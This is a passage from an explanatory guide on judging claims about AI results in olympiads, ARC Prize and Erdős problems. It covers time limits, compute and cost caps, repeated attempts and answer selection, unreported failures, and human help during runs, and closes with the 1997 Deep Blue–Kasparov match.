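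A question that says only "within nine hours" is harder to resolve because it doesn't specify how to count time when problems run in parallel. Kimi K3's 17.4 hours exceeds the limit if the problems ran one after another, or if the question adds up the time for each problem. But if the 17.4 hours is already a sum and all six problems ran at once, the whole run may have ended when Problem 3 did, after 8 hours and 11 minutes, which would meet a nine-hour wall-clock limit. The natural reading of the limit is the total time a student gets for the two papers, working on one problem at a time, and Kimi K3 fails on that reading. The resolver should still check when each problem started and finished in Das's own logs, because a total in a press report doesn't show how he calculated it.

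If the question has no time condition, taking 17.4 hours does not disqualify Kimi K3. A resolver who rejected it for being slow would be adding a rule after people had placed their bets.

### For and against a strict limit

The best argument for a strict time limit is that the medal cut-offs are based on the scores of students who worked under one. If Gowers is right that they would have scored higher with days for each problem, the cut-offs would have risen too. A three-day score of 28 therefore has no clear human equivalent, because no group of students has taken the exam under those conditions.

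A time limit also determines when an attempt has failed. Without one, a developer whose system hasn't solved Problem 6 can keep it running and say that it hasn't finished. Even on easier problems, some solutions come late. On 660 past Putnam problems, *Seed-Prover 1.5* found most of its solutions in the first few hours but kept finding more until the 53rd hour.

However, a machine's speed depends partly on its owner's hardware and budget. If two developers ran identical software, and one finished in four hours and the other in five because the first had more chips, a 4.5-hour limit would accept only the first result. Systems also get faster, as the olympiad results show, so a limit may exclude a system for a weakness that lasts only a few months. Litt noted that high-quality mathematical research takes months or years. Someone interested in research may reasonably not care whether a proof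 took an afternoon or a weekend.

These are good reasons for a drafter to leave the limit out, especially when the question concerns an open problem, which has no exam time limit. But they don't allow a resolver to ignore a limit that traders could read. ByteDance's solution to Problem 3 took five hours, so it fails a 4.5-hour limit. A student would also get no credit for work done in an extra half-hour. A faster version could still satisfy a later year's question.

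A question that mentions the olympiad but not the time is harder to judge. "Reaches a gold-medal score" most naturally refers to points, so a slow system can qualify. "Wins gold under contest conditions" includes the limit of 4.5 hours per session. A drafter who wants the time limit to restrict how much computation a system uses should also cap total machine time or spending, since running more copies can get far more work done in the same time.

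### When the clock starts and stops

For a machine, the clock should start when the system, or anyone working on its behalf, first receives the problem. DeepMind's time of 19 seconds and ByteDance's time of two seconds are both measured from a later point, after a person had translated the geometry problem into formal language. That translation probably took longer than either machine needed to solve the problem. Someone writing a question can choose the later starting point if they treat the formal version like the translations students receive, but they should then state that choice in the question.

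Training on the contest problems themselves should count towards the time limit, but general training before the contest should not, just as a student's years of practice don't. In 2024, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems during the contest and learned from proving them until it found a full solution. A developer who left this stage out as "training" could make a run of several days look like one of a few hours.

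The clock should stop when nobody can change the final answer, and a crash or restart doesn't reset it. Choosing between drafts, checking the argument and writing it up all count, because students do these things before time runs out. Luong and Lockhart report that in 2024 experts had to translate the formal proofs back into ordinary language. If markers will grade the prose version, the time spent on translation counts too.

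The best evidence comes from someone other than the developer. If a contest official records when the problem went out and when the answer came back, the run can't have taken longer than the time between them. Axiom says that an official Putnam proctor supplied its problems after each part began, so the start has an outside witness. The company released its proofs on 8 January 2026, about a month after the exam, so we can't tell from the release which eight proofs existed at 16:00 on 6 December. A developer who wants to keep a proof private at first can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, before the deadline and the proof later. Anyone can then check that the proof matches the hash.

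An official score may not show that a system met the time limit. The IMO confirmed that DeepMind's 2025 answers were correct, but its review did not cover the system or the process, so the only evidence that the system finished within 4.5 hours is the company's own statement. ByteDance's certified score of 30 points took three days. In 2026 the companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to submit within a set time, but NDTV's report doesn't give the limit.

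Within such a window, the resolver depends on the developer's logs, which should show the start and finish for each problem, the number of copies, and any runs the developer abandoned. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers went further and suggested that, with enough resources, several AIs could each make many independent attempts at every problem. Researchers could then compare the approaches and how long each attempt took. This would help with close cases, such as a system that finishes once in four hours and takes seven on most other tries. It has met a 4.5-hour limit on that one run, but a question about whether it can do so reliably should resolve no.

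## Checking compute and cost limits

Rule writers can limit computation as well as time by capping the hardware, the money spent or the amount of text the system generates. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a yearly competition for AI programs, has used several of these caps, and its results show how much a ruling can depend on which cap applies.

The competition began with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids and has its own hidden rule, which turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver gets two attempts to find the rule and apply it to a new input. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

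### What each kind of cap favours

The simplest way to cap compute is to give every entrant the same machine for the same number of hours. ARC Prize does this through Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Entrants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it without internet access. Nobody has to estimate the price of the compute, and a wealthy entrant gets no more chips than anyone else during the run.

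This cap favours small models and affects which methods are worth trying. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes two ways the team could use its 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 chips. A model could write many independent programs for each task or improve its earlier drafts. The team estimated that improving drafts becomes worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of programs per task, more than a model with four billion parameters could write in the time. With ten times the hardware, improving drafts might have been the better choice.

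A dollar limit per run allows the testing of commercial models that can't run on Kaggle. ARC Prize sets this limit at $10,000 for the models it tests itself. A system can spend a few cents on an easy task and hundreds of dollars on a hard one, as long as the total stays under the limit. With a $10,000 limit, the average budget per task falls from $100 on a set of 100 tasks to $25 on a set of 400.

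With a dollar cap per task, the length of the test doesn't affect how much the system can spend per task. The drafter should state whether the cap applies to the average or to every task separately. If it applies to every task, the system can't save money on easy tasks to spend on hard ones, which could change its score.

A drafter can also cap tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that companies charge for. Price changes don't affect a token cap. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, so the cap favours large models that reason briefly. The amount of reasoning varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, according to Chollet and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and its Deep Think version used 138,000.

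All of these caps apply only to the run, not to the training that came before it. ARC Prize's rules for outside submissions explicitly allow unlimited spending on pre-training.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model at two levels of compute. The main test used 100 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but sends to companies' servers when it tests their models. ARC Prize also ran o3 on 400 public tasks. The figures below come from its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) after several revisions.

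| Tasks | Compute | Score | Tokens | Cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | Low | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | High | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | Low | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 |
| 400 public | High | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

The high setting used about 172 times as much compute as the low one, mostly because it drew 1,024 samples per task instead of six. A time limit would have reflected little of this increase, since the average time per task on the semi-private set rose less than elevenfold, from 1.3 minutes to 13.8. The extra compute raised the score by about 12 percentage points and cost roughly $453,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle.

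The 75.7% run met the $10,000 limit and took first place on ARC Prize's public leaderboard. The 87.5% run did not qualify, though it passed the 85% required for the competition's Grand Prize. People who read news of the result could easily have thought that OpenAI had won the prize or narrowly missed it.

OpenAI's o3 could not have won the Grand Prize, then $600,000, regardless of how much it cost to run. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute described the prize's conditions in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* A program had to score at least 85% on a different, fully private set of tasks and finish within 12 hours on the competition's servers, without internet access. Its developers also had to publish the code. Anyone outside OpenAI could reach o3 only over the internet, so it could not run on those servers, and OpenAI had not released the code.

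A resolver could therefore rule differently on the same run, depending on the question. If the question is whether an AI will score 85% on the semi-private set, the answer is yes. With the $10,000 limit added, the answer is no, because the only run within the limit scored 75.7%. If the question is whether anyone will win the Grand Prize, the answer is no, for reasons mostly unrelated to money.

### A cost that changed after the run

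OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so the first costs were estimates. Simon Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded $6,677 for the low-compute run on the 400 public tasks. ARC Prize withheld the cost of the high-compute runs, so Willison multiplied the low-compute cost by 172 to get about $1.15 million for the public set. His estimate appears too high, because the high-compute run on those tasks used about 86 times as many tokens, according to ARC Prize's published counts.

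In March 2025, ARC Prize recalculated the costs using the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, told TechCrunch that o1-pro was still a proxy, but a closer match because of how much test-time compute it used. The estimate for the high-compute setting rose from about $3,000 per task to perhaps $30,000, although *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next set of puzzles, put it at $20,000. ARC Prize changed its figures again in December 2025, using the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

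The table shows the figures for the two cheaper runs across these changes. The first two figures for the semi-private run are the published costs per task multiplied by 100.

| Price basis | 75.7% run, semi-private | 82.8% run, public |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | About $2,000 | $6,677 |
| o1-pro, March 2025 | About $20,000 | $66,772 |
| o3-pro, December 2025 | $2,680 | $8,880 by calculation |

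Both runs cost under $10,000 at the original price, went over it at the March 2025 price and would be under it again at the latest price, although their token counts stayed the same. ARC Prize's post still lists the public run at $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens. That is ten times the original rate, while the other three rows match the $80 rate exactly. The $66,772 is probably left over from March 2025. At the $80 rate stated in the post's notes, the run would cost $8,880.

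The repricing also pushed the cost of the run that had topped the leaderboard over the leaderboard's limit. According to Knoop, ARC Prize kept o3 on the leaderboard with the label "preview" until OpenAI announced a price. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* carried a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run and that preview results are unofficial. The 87.5% run exceeds that limit at all three prices.

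A resolver should first check whether the question names a date for the price. If it doesn't, the fairest choice is the best estimate available when the question closed, because traders could not have known about a later price list. On that basis, a question about scoring 75% for under $10,000 by the end of 2024 resolves yes. If the resolver had used the newest figure instead, the answer would have been no in April 2025 and yes in January 2026.

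ARC Prize uses retail prices rather than a company's internal costs, which outsiders can't check. But the developer sets the retail price, so it could bring a system under a cap by offering a discount, or raise the price to push a rival's system over the cap if the rival pays to use the developer's model. If a question specifies a limit in tokens or chip-hours, a price change can't affect the answer.

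The drafter should also define a run. ARC Prize's current policy applies the $10,000 limit to a single run on the semi-private tasks. If a question's limit instead covered both of o3's low-compute runs together, o3 would fail, because the total at the latest price would be $11,560.

### The ARC Prize since o3

For 2025, the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder tasks. ARC Prize (2025) offered a Grand Prize of $700,000 for scoring 85% on the private tasks at a cost of about $2.50 per task. It doubled Kaggle's hardware allowance to about $50 worth and required teams to publish their solutions before seeing their final scores.

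None of the 1,455 teams came close to 85%. The best was NVARC, a pair of NVIDIA researchers, with 24.03%. Its program used a model with four billion parameters. Chollet and colleagues report that the program relied heavily on artificial training data and cost $0.20 per task. Kaggle's $50 hardware allowance works out at $0.42 for each of the 120 private tasks, so the $0.20 figure probably counts the 120 semi-private tasks as well. In practice, the allowance was much stricter than the $2.50 condition.

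Commercial models scored higher at a higher cost per task. ARC Prize verified a score of 54% at $31 per task for a system that Poetiq, an AI company, built around Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Both results beat NVARC's, but neither could count towards the Grand Prize because the model ran on Google's servers.

The 2026 rules changed the meaning of "Grand Prize". In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the $275,000 Grand Prize now goes to the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria. Reaching 85% earns a separate bonus of $150,000. The organisers intend to carry this bonus over to 2027 if nobody earns it. A forecaster who asked in 2025 whether anyone would win the Grand Prize by the end of 2026 almost certainly meant the 85% score, so an award for the best written account should not resolve that question yes.

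The offline and open-source rules remain. Submissions close on 2 November 2026, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December, so the bonus is still unclaimed. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports an entry that has already passed the 2025 winner, with 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Case and Danger combined NVARC's program with their own, which uses no neural network and gets through all 240 tasks in under five minutes, leaving nearly all the allowed time for NVARC's. Their program alone scored 13.33% on the public tasks and cost $0.000035 per task.

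A third set, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible program that scores 100%. According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs won the first interim award, for the leading open-source entries up to the end of June, with a program that uses a small open-source language model to write and run Python code.

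ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, outside the competition, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% at about $19,000 with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Like o3, Astra can't run offline on Kaggle, so it could not have won the competition even with a perfect score.

These runs also broke ARC Prize's own testing policy, which limits the cost of a semi-private run to $10,000. Astra's twelve runs each cost between $17,332 and $49,791, and the announcement does not explain the exception. Astra's results therefore count for a question that requires only a score published by ARC Prize, but not for one that requires a score within its stated cost limit. A resolver should not assume that a published run met the limit.

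Reducing a model's reasoning doesn't always save money. With the standard harness, Astra cost the least and scored highest at its highest reasoning setting. With reasoning switched off, it cost nearly twice as much and scored 35.2%. A system that understands a game poorly may need more turns to finish it, and each turn adds to the cost.

### Budgets for mathematics

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize applies similar limits to mathematics. Entrants' programs run offline on Kaggle's hardware for a fixed time, and winners must publish their work. NuminaMath, the system that Tao contrasted with DeepMind's in 2024, won the first round. The organisers have compared the competition's entries with an OpenAI model that used far more compute. This comparison changes both the model and the budget, so the gap in scores doesn't show how much either contributed. To separate the two effects, a judge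 would need results for the open programs on the larger budget, or for OpenAI's model on the smaller one.

FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that Epoch AI introduced in September 2026, has a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved two problems within that limit. It reportedly solved five across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

With a cap of $300 per problem, one pass through all 68 problems would cost at most $20,400. The larger total is more than ten times that, or over $44,000 for each solved problem, including the money spent on failures. On these figures, the answer is no if a question asks whether Astra can solve three of the problems under Epoch AI's cap, but yes if it asks only whether Astra has solved three, provided the solutions are correct.

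The time and cost limits can also stop different kinds of systems. A system that reasons slowly on cheap hardware may run out of time with most of its $300 unspent, while one that runs many copies may spend the money within an hour. The resolver should check which limit ended each failed attempt, because a later price cut would help only the system that ran out of money.

### Do caps measure intelligence?

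Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills and solve new problems efficiently. By this definition, a score is incomplete without its cost, so ARC Prize's leaderboard plots score against cost. Mitchell also says the original puzzles interested her partly because she assumed they would be solved with little computation. After the o3 result, she wrote on Bluesky that solving the tasks by "brute-force compute defeats the original purpose".

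The history of ARC-AGI-1 gives this view some support. According to ARC Prize, a program that tried combinations of operations could score up to 50%, while large language models of the time scored close to zero. Few people would call that program more intelligent than a person who solves one puzzle by looking at it. Without some limit on compute, a judge can't tell from the score whether a system found the rule or tried every combination.

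But Mitchell later withdrew the phrase "brute force", because o3 generates its chains of reasoning with some intelligence, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same scores. ARC Prize also expected the cost of such performance to fall quickly over the following months and years. If so, the cap mainly determined when the organisers would recognise an ability that already existed. ARC Prize reported in the same post that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could already score 81% on the private tasks, not far behind o3.

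The capped competition doesn't isolate efficient learning very well either. Mitchell was disappointed with the 2024 winners, who stayed within the hardware limit but trained their models on many extra puzzles made from the public ones. NVARC's artificial data served a similar purpose a year later. Because the limit covers only the run, entrants have a strong incentive to do the compute-heavy work beforehand.

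CompressARC, whose paper won third prize in 2025, is a better test of Chollet's idea because it isn't trained before the run. It starts afresh on each puzzle and takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics chip. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but the 20 minutes includes all of the system's training, whereas NVARC's $0.20 per task does not.

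Capped entries on ARC-AGI-2 have improved from 24% to about 32%, still well short of the 54% that Poetiq's more expensive system reached in 2025. If caps only delayed recognition, capped entries should eventually match the expensive ones. Chollet and colleagues think that engineering can now close the gap in accuracy, but that closing the gap in efficiency needs new scientific ideas. If they are right, the cap tests for efficiency that the expensive systems haven't yet shown. The evidence so far fits their view, though one more year of competition is a short time to catch up.

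A forecasting question can leave this open by asking about the same score at $1, $100 and $10,000 per task. Mitchell similarly suggested stricter limits on time and cost, or else separate categories for different amounts of compute. The case for a cap is weaker for an open mathematical problem, because a correct proof is equally true whether it cost $300 or $44,000, and mathematicians can use it from the day it appears. The cap matters if the question is about how cheaply or routinely a system can produce such proofs.

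## Counting attempts and selected answers

Most of the extra compute in o3's high-compute ARC-AGI-1 run went to repeated attempts at each task. A developer who publishes one answer per problem may have done something similar, and readers can't tell from the answer whether it was the system's first attempt or was selected from a thousand. Researchers use the term best-of-n when a system produces n answers and a person or program picks the one to submit. In her Scientific American article, Riehl compares this to several students who work separately, then meet and hand in only the best solution. She expects that the human contestants' scores would also rise if the rules let them do this.

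### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a system has probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it fails once is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that solves a problem 5% of the time fails 32 attempts in a row with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%, so it succeeds at least once about 81% of the time. It needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of solving the problem at least once, and 90 for a 99% chance.

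Repeated attempts by the same model are rarely independent, because the model tends to get stuck at the same points. An average success rate of 5% could mean that a system always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the other nineteen, in which case 32 attempts would solve no more problems than one.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra more than once on most of their 68 open problems. On the 61 problems with at least two completed attempts, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, Astra should have solved about 13 of the 61 problems at least once, but it solved five. It made ten attempts in total at two of those five, and all ten succeeded, while all 172 attempts at the other 56 problems failed. The attempts differed in budget and set-up, so the comparison is rough.

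### Who picks the answer

The 81% is the chance that at least one of the 32 answers is right. The submitted answer is right that often only if the selection method always picks a right answer when there is one. If the answer is picked at random, the chance falls back to 5%.

With a proof checker, the system can get the full benefit of producing 32 answers. If they are Lean proofs of a correctly translated statement, Lean rejects the bad ones and the system submits one that passes, so nobody has to know the solution in advance. In FrontierMath Erdős, even a single "attempt" works like this, because the system keeps revising its work until the checker accepts a proof or the system reaches its time or money limit.

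A model can also choose among its own answers, less reliably. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers with one sample per question on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question school contest with whole-number answers. The average rose to 12.5 when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 13.9 when a trained scoring program ranked 1,000 samples. If every sample had independently had a 74% chance (11.1 out of 15) of being right on every question, 64 samples would almost certainly have included at least one right answer to each question.

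Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is often not the case for a system that is right 5% of the time. Voting doesn't work for written proofs, because no two have the same wording. The model has to compare whole arguments instead, as in the knockout bracket MathArena used with public models.

If a person chooses which of the system's answers to submit, the result combines the system's work with that person's judgement. A mathematician who reads 32 proofs and submits the only sound one has identified the sound proof, which the system may be unable to do itself. A question about what an AI can do alone should not resolve yes on that evidence.

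In a programming contest, the judge runs each submitted program on the official tests and returns a score, so submitting is the most reliable way to choose among candidate programs. A contestant with unlimited submissions could submit every candidate and keep the best result, so the contest has to limit submissions.

When a system writes 32 drafts of an answer, a resolver has to decide whether to treat them as one contestant's rough work or as entries from 32 contestants. They are rough work if the system chooses among them itself within the time limit, using only information that a student could also have. They are closer to entries from 32 contestants if a person chooses among them, or if the official judge scores more of them than the rules allow a student to submit.

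### The 2024 informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024, contestants had ten hours to solve six problems worth a total of 600 points. Each problem has several subtasks, which carry separate points. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the best score on each subtask counts.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training in programming, under the same time and submission limits. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company's paper on the result, the system wrote thousands of candidate programs and then had to choose 50 per problem. It generated 256 test inputs for each subtask and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups using a learned score, with penalties for failed tests, and submitted programs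 from the top groups, starting with the hardest subtask. When the judge awarded full marks on a subtask, the system moved to another.

The table compares the results with the gold threshold of about 360 points.

| System | How it chose programs | Submissions per problem | Score | Gold level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random (calculated average) | 50 | 156 | No |
| o1-ioi | Grouping and ranking | 50 | 213 | No |
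| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 | Yes |
| o3 | The 50 with the most test-time compute, out of 1,024 | 50 | 395.64 | Yes |

The score of 213 put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it passed the gold threshold by about two points and needed no selection strategy, because the official scoring did the selecting. The 149-point gap between the two scores suggests that o1-ioi had written many good programs but failed to select them.

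A question about whether an AI would win gold at the 2024 IOI should therefore resolve no based on o1-ioi's results. The system scored 362.14 with 200 times the permitted number of submissions. OpenAI stated the relaxed limit clearly in both its announcement and its paper, but people can leave out details of the condition when they repeat the claim. The abstract of a talk by one of the researchers, El-Kishky (2024), *OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI*, says that the system "with enough submissions, achieved gold", a phrase that omits the number of submissions.

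The later o3 model reached gold level within the 50-submission limit and with a much simpler selection rule. OpenAI tested it after the contest, using a version whose training data ended before the 2024 IOI, and searched that data for the contest problems. The result can satisfy a question about reaching a gold-level score under the submission limit, but not one that requires taking part in the live contest. In a retrospective test, a developer can also repeat the whole test, with 50 submissions each time, and publish the best total. Nothing in OpenAI's paper suggests that the company did this, but a resolver should ask.

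Even a detailed paper can leave the number of attempts unclear. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives the number of candidate programs for o1-ioi as 10,000 per subtask in one section and 10,000 per problem in another. Each problem has several subtasks, so the first figure implies several times as many programs.

### What one submission meant in 2025

The 2025 IOI again allowed up to 50 submissions per problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI kept to this limit in the online track and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. OpenAI used an ensemble of general-purpose models, so even a single submission could have been selected from programs written by different models.

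Teams using openly available models have published more about how they choose which programs to submit. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a method much like o1-ioi's. The method groups similar programs, then takes one from each group in turn, favouring programs with the longest reasoning because length is a rough sign of correctness.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes 40 programs per round, given the official verdicts on its earlier submissions. The paper reports 439.28 points on the 2025 IOI problems, a gold-medal score, within 2,000 generated programs, and 507.66 within 5,000. It allows up to 50 rounds for each subtask, whereas the IOI allows 50 submissions for a whole problem. A resolver should check how many programs the judge scored for each problem before accepting either score as obtained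 under contest rules.

At the IMO the same year, "one submission" meant the one proof per problem that the markers received. DeepMind did not say how many parallel solutions went into each proof. OpenAI's Noam Brown said in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that his team had also scaled up parallel compute, using several agents, but he declined to go into much detail about the techniques.

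In the interview, Sheryl Hsu said the team had used a lot of compute on Problem 6, and that the model eventually returned "no answer". The system could therefore select among its attempts by withholding a doubtful one, as students can. Alex Wei said he had checked the proofs by hand before they went to the graders, because he was curious, but he did not describe rejecting or replacing any. The team posted the original proofs instead of a more readable version rewritten by ChatGPT, so readers can see what the model wrote, but not what it discarded.

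In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei and Hsu discussed the longer thinking time and the unanswered sixth problem, but did not say how many candidate proofs there were. IMO president Gregor Dolinar said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, so no outsider could check whether each proof came from the only run on that problem or the best of several.

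A question that asks only for a gold-level score can still be answered yes if the developer hasn't said how many attempts the system made. If the question requires a single attempt, the missing information leaves that condition unproven.

### Failures that nobody announces

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to a group of developers. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of reaching gold at an olympiad, and only those that succeed announce their results. The chance of at least one announcement is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The public would see a gold medal and no failures, even though each system had a 90% chance of failing. The team leader in Tao's hypothetical who quietly withdraws the team also keeps a failure off the public record.

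Tao (2026) wrote in January that people who get nowhere with an AI tool on an open mathematical problem have little incentive to say so, and that when they do, the news spreads less than a success would. He praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for recording both successes and failures when language models attempt open problems. Their results put the success rate on the Erdős problems, questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at only a percentage point or two. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported these failures alongside a new success, which Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem.

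In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later in 2026, Tao said he knew of three efforts to run leading models on every Erdős problem. They had produced some minor observations and found a few existing solutions in the literature, but no further solutions by AI alone. He said AI tools "can buy scale, and you just pick the winners".

A developer could reply that failed attempts don't make a correct proof less correct. Mathematicians don't publish most of their failed ideas either, and a user who can check answers easily may be happy to pay for a hundred attempts to get one success. Tao accepts part of this argument, writing that with more than 600 problems still open, even a success rate of 1% or 2% gives an impressively large set of contributions.

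This is a good reply when the question is whether any AI has solved a particular problem, since one valid proof is enough to show that one has. It fails when the claim is about how often a system succeeds, or how it compares with a rival whose failures are public. A forecaster who estimates next year's chances from this year's announcements will be too optimistic.

Adamczewski and Bloom show how a developer could report results from both single and repeated attempts. They chose the problems in advance, based each model's score on one attempt at each problem, and published the scores of the four models that solved nothing. They listed Astra's repeated attempts separately, with the number of tries and the failures. Astra's score of 3% is hard to compare with the similar rate Tao quoted in January, because Bloom had selected these problems for their difficulty and interest, while Tao described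 the earlier successes as overwhelmingly on easy problems.

### What a judge should request

The judge should ask how many runs the developer made on each problem, including runs that crashed, runs the developer stopped early, and runs that used other versions of the model. The developer should explain what it counts as a run, because one run may contain thousands of drafts. For a contest with automatic scoring, the judge also needs to know how many programs the official tests scored.

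The developer should state the rule for selecting the published answer precisely enough for someone else to apply it to the same drafts. The judge should find out which person or program chose the answer and whether they had access to official answers, hidden tests or a marker's comments. If the developer keeps the rejected drafts, an outsider can check a sample of them to see whether the rule would have picked the published answer.

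Finally, the judge should look for a dated record showing that the developer set the selection rule before the run. OpenAI tuned o1-ioi's ranking on problems from earlier years, which is a reasonable way to set a rule without seeing the new problems. *IMO 2025* (2025), a post about that year's olympiad, argues that someone outside the AI companies should set and publish the test conditions.

A rule fixed in advance sometimes excludes a good result from a developer's score. During the single-attempt test, Astra also disproved Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. The attempt cost $405 at Astra's actual prices, above the $300 limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score and reported it with the additional attempts.

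## Checking for human help during the run

A human in the loop is someone who steers, corrects or selects a system's work between the start of the run and the submitted answer, such as a person who picks the best of 32 proofs. Human involvement can range from restarting a frozen computer to suggesting the key idea of a proof, so a judge who learns that somebody intervened has to find out what that person contributed.

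### From starting the run to giving hints

The table lists six kinds of help, roughly from the smallest contribution to the largest.

| Kind of help | What the person adds | Does it break a ban on human help? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the run | The problem and a prompt | No |
| Restarting crashed software | Running time | No, if the system continues from its saved work |
| Writing up the result | Wording and layout | Only if the writer completes the argument |
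| Choosing among answers | A judgement about which answer is right | Yes |
| Correcting errors | The location of a mistake, or its repair | Yes |
| Giving hints | Part of the solution | Yes |

Help listed near the top of the table can be larger than it looks. A prompt may name the technique to try, and an engineer who restarts a run because it is going badly has discarded a failed attempt.

Writing up a result can also involve real mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The organisers tried to fix minor formatting errors that stopped a solution from compiling, which added nothing to the proofs. But the referees found that the systems tended to explain routine steps in detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing only "standard arguments".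 Anyone who filled in the missing argument while tidying up such a proof would be doing the most difficult part.

The value of a hint depends little on its length. Choosing one of 32 drafts conveys at most five bits of information, since 2^5 = 32, but a hint of a few words can help far more. One First Proof problem asks for which probabilities p a weighted sum of random zeros and ones reaches its average with probability at least p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who wrote the problem, said the most important element of their proof was noticing a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old. Mentioning that conjecture to a system would have given away the main idea.

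Richard Schwartz, another contributor, thought a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof of a related conjecture could solve his problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know the proof might work on the problem for years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting that proof. They had received only the problem, so they deserve credit for recognising that the proof was relevant. If a person had typed in the title of Schwartz's paper, much of that credit would belong to the person.

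Corrections vary in how much they help a system. Telling it that a proof is wrong helps about as much as a rejection from Lean. Pointing to the faulty step saves it from having to search for the error, and a person who supplies the repair becomes a co-author of the proof.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. The rules let IBM's team modify the program between games. During a game, a member of the team sat at the board, typed in Kasparov's moves and played the computer's replies, but nobody was supposed to influence those replies.

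IBM's team included several strong players. In their account from the same year, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat say that grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on the program's chess knowledge since August 1996. Kasparov could also prepare between games with helpers, including grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian.

The team fixed one bug the day after Game 1, which Kasparov won. On its 44th move in that game, Deep Blue had moved a rook to the far end of the board for no obvious reason. Murray Campbell, one of the developers, later told the writer Nate Silver that the bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it had played one at random. Kasparov's side, unaware of the bug, concluded from the move that the machine must have seen more than 20 moves ahead.

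Deep Blue played very differently in Game 2. It could have won pawns with a queen move to b6, but played a quiet bishop move to e4 that left Kasparov with no counterplay. Kasparov resigned, and analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw. After Game 3 he suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He thought only the world's top players would find the bishop move, and he did not see how a machine that found it could then miss what he considered an easy draw.

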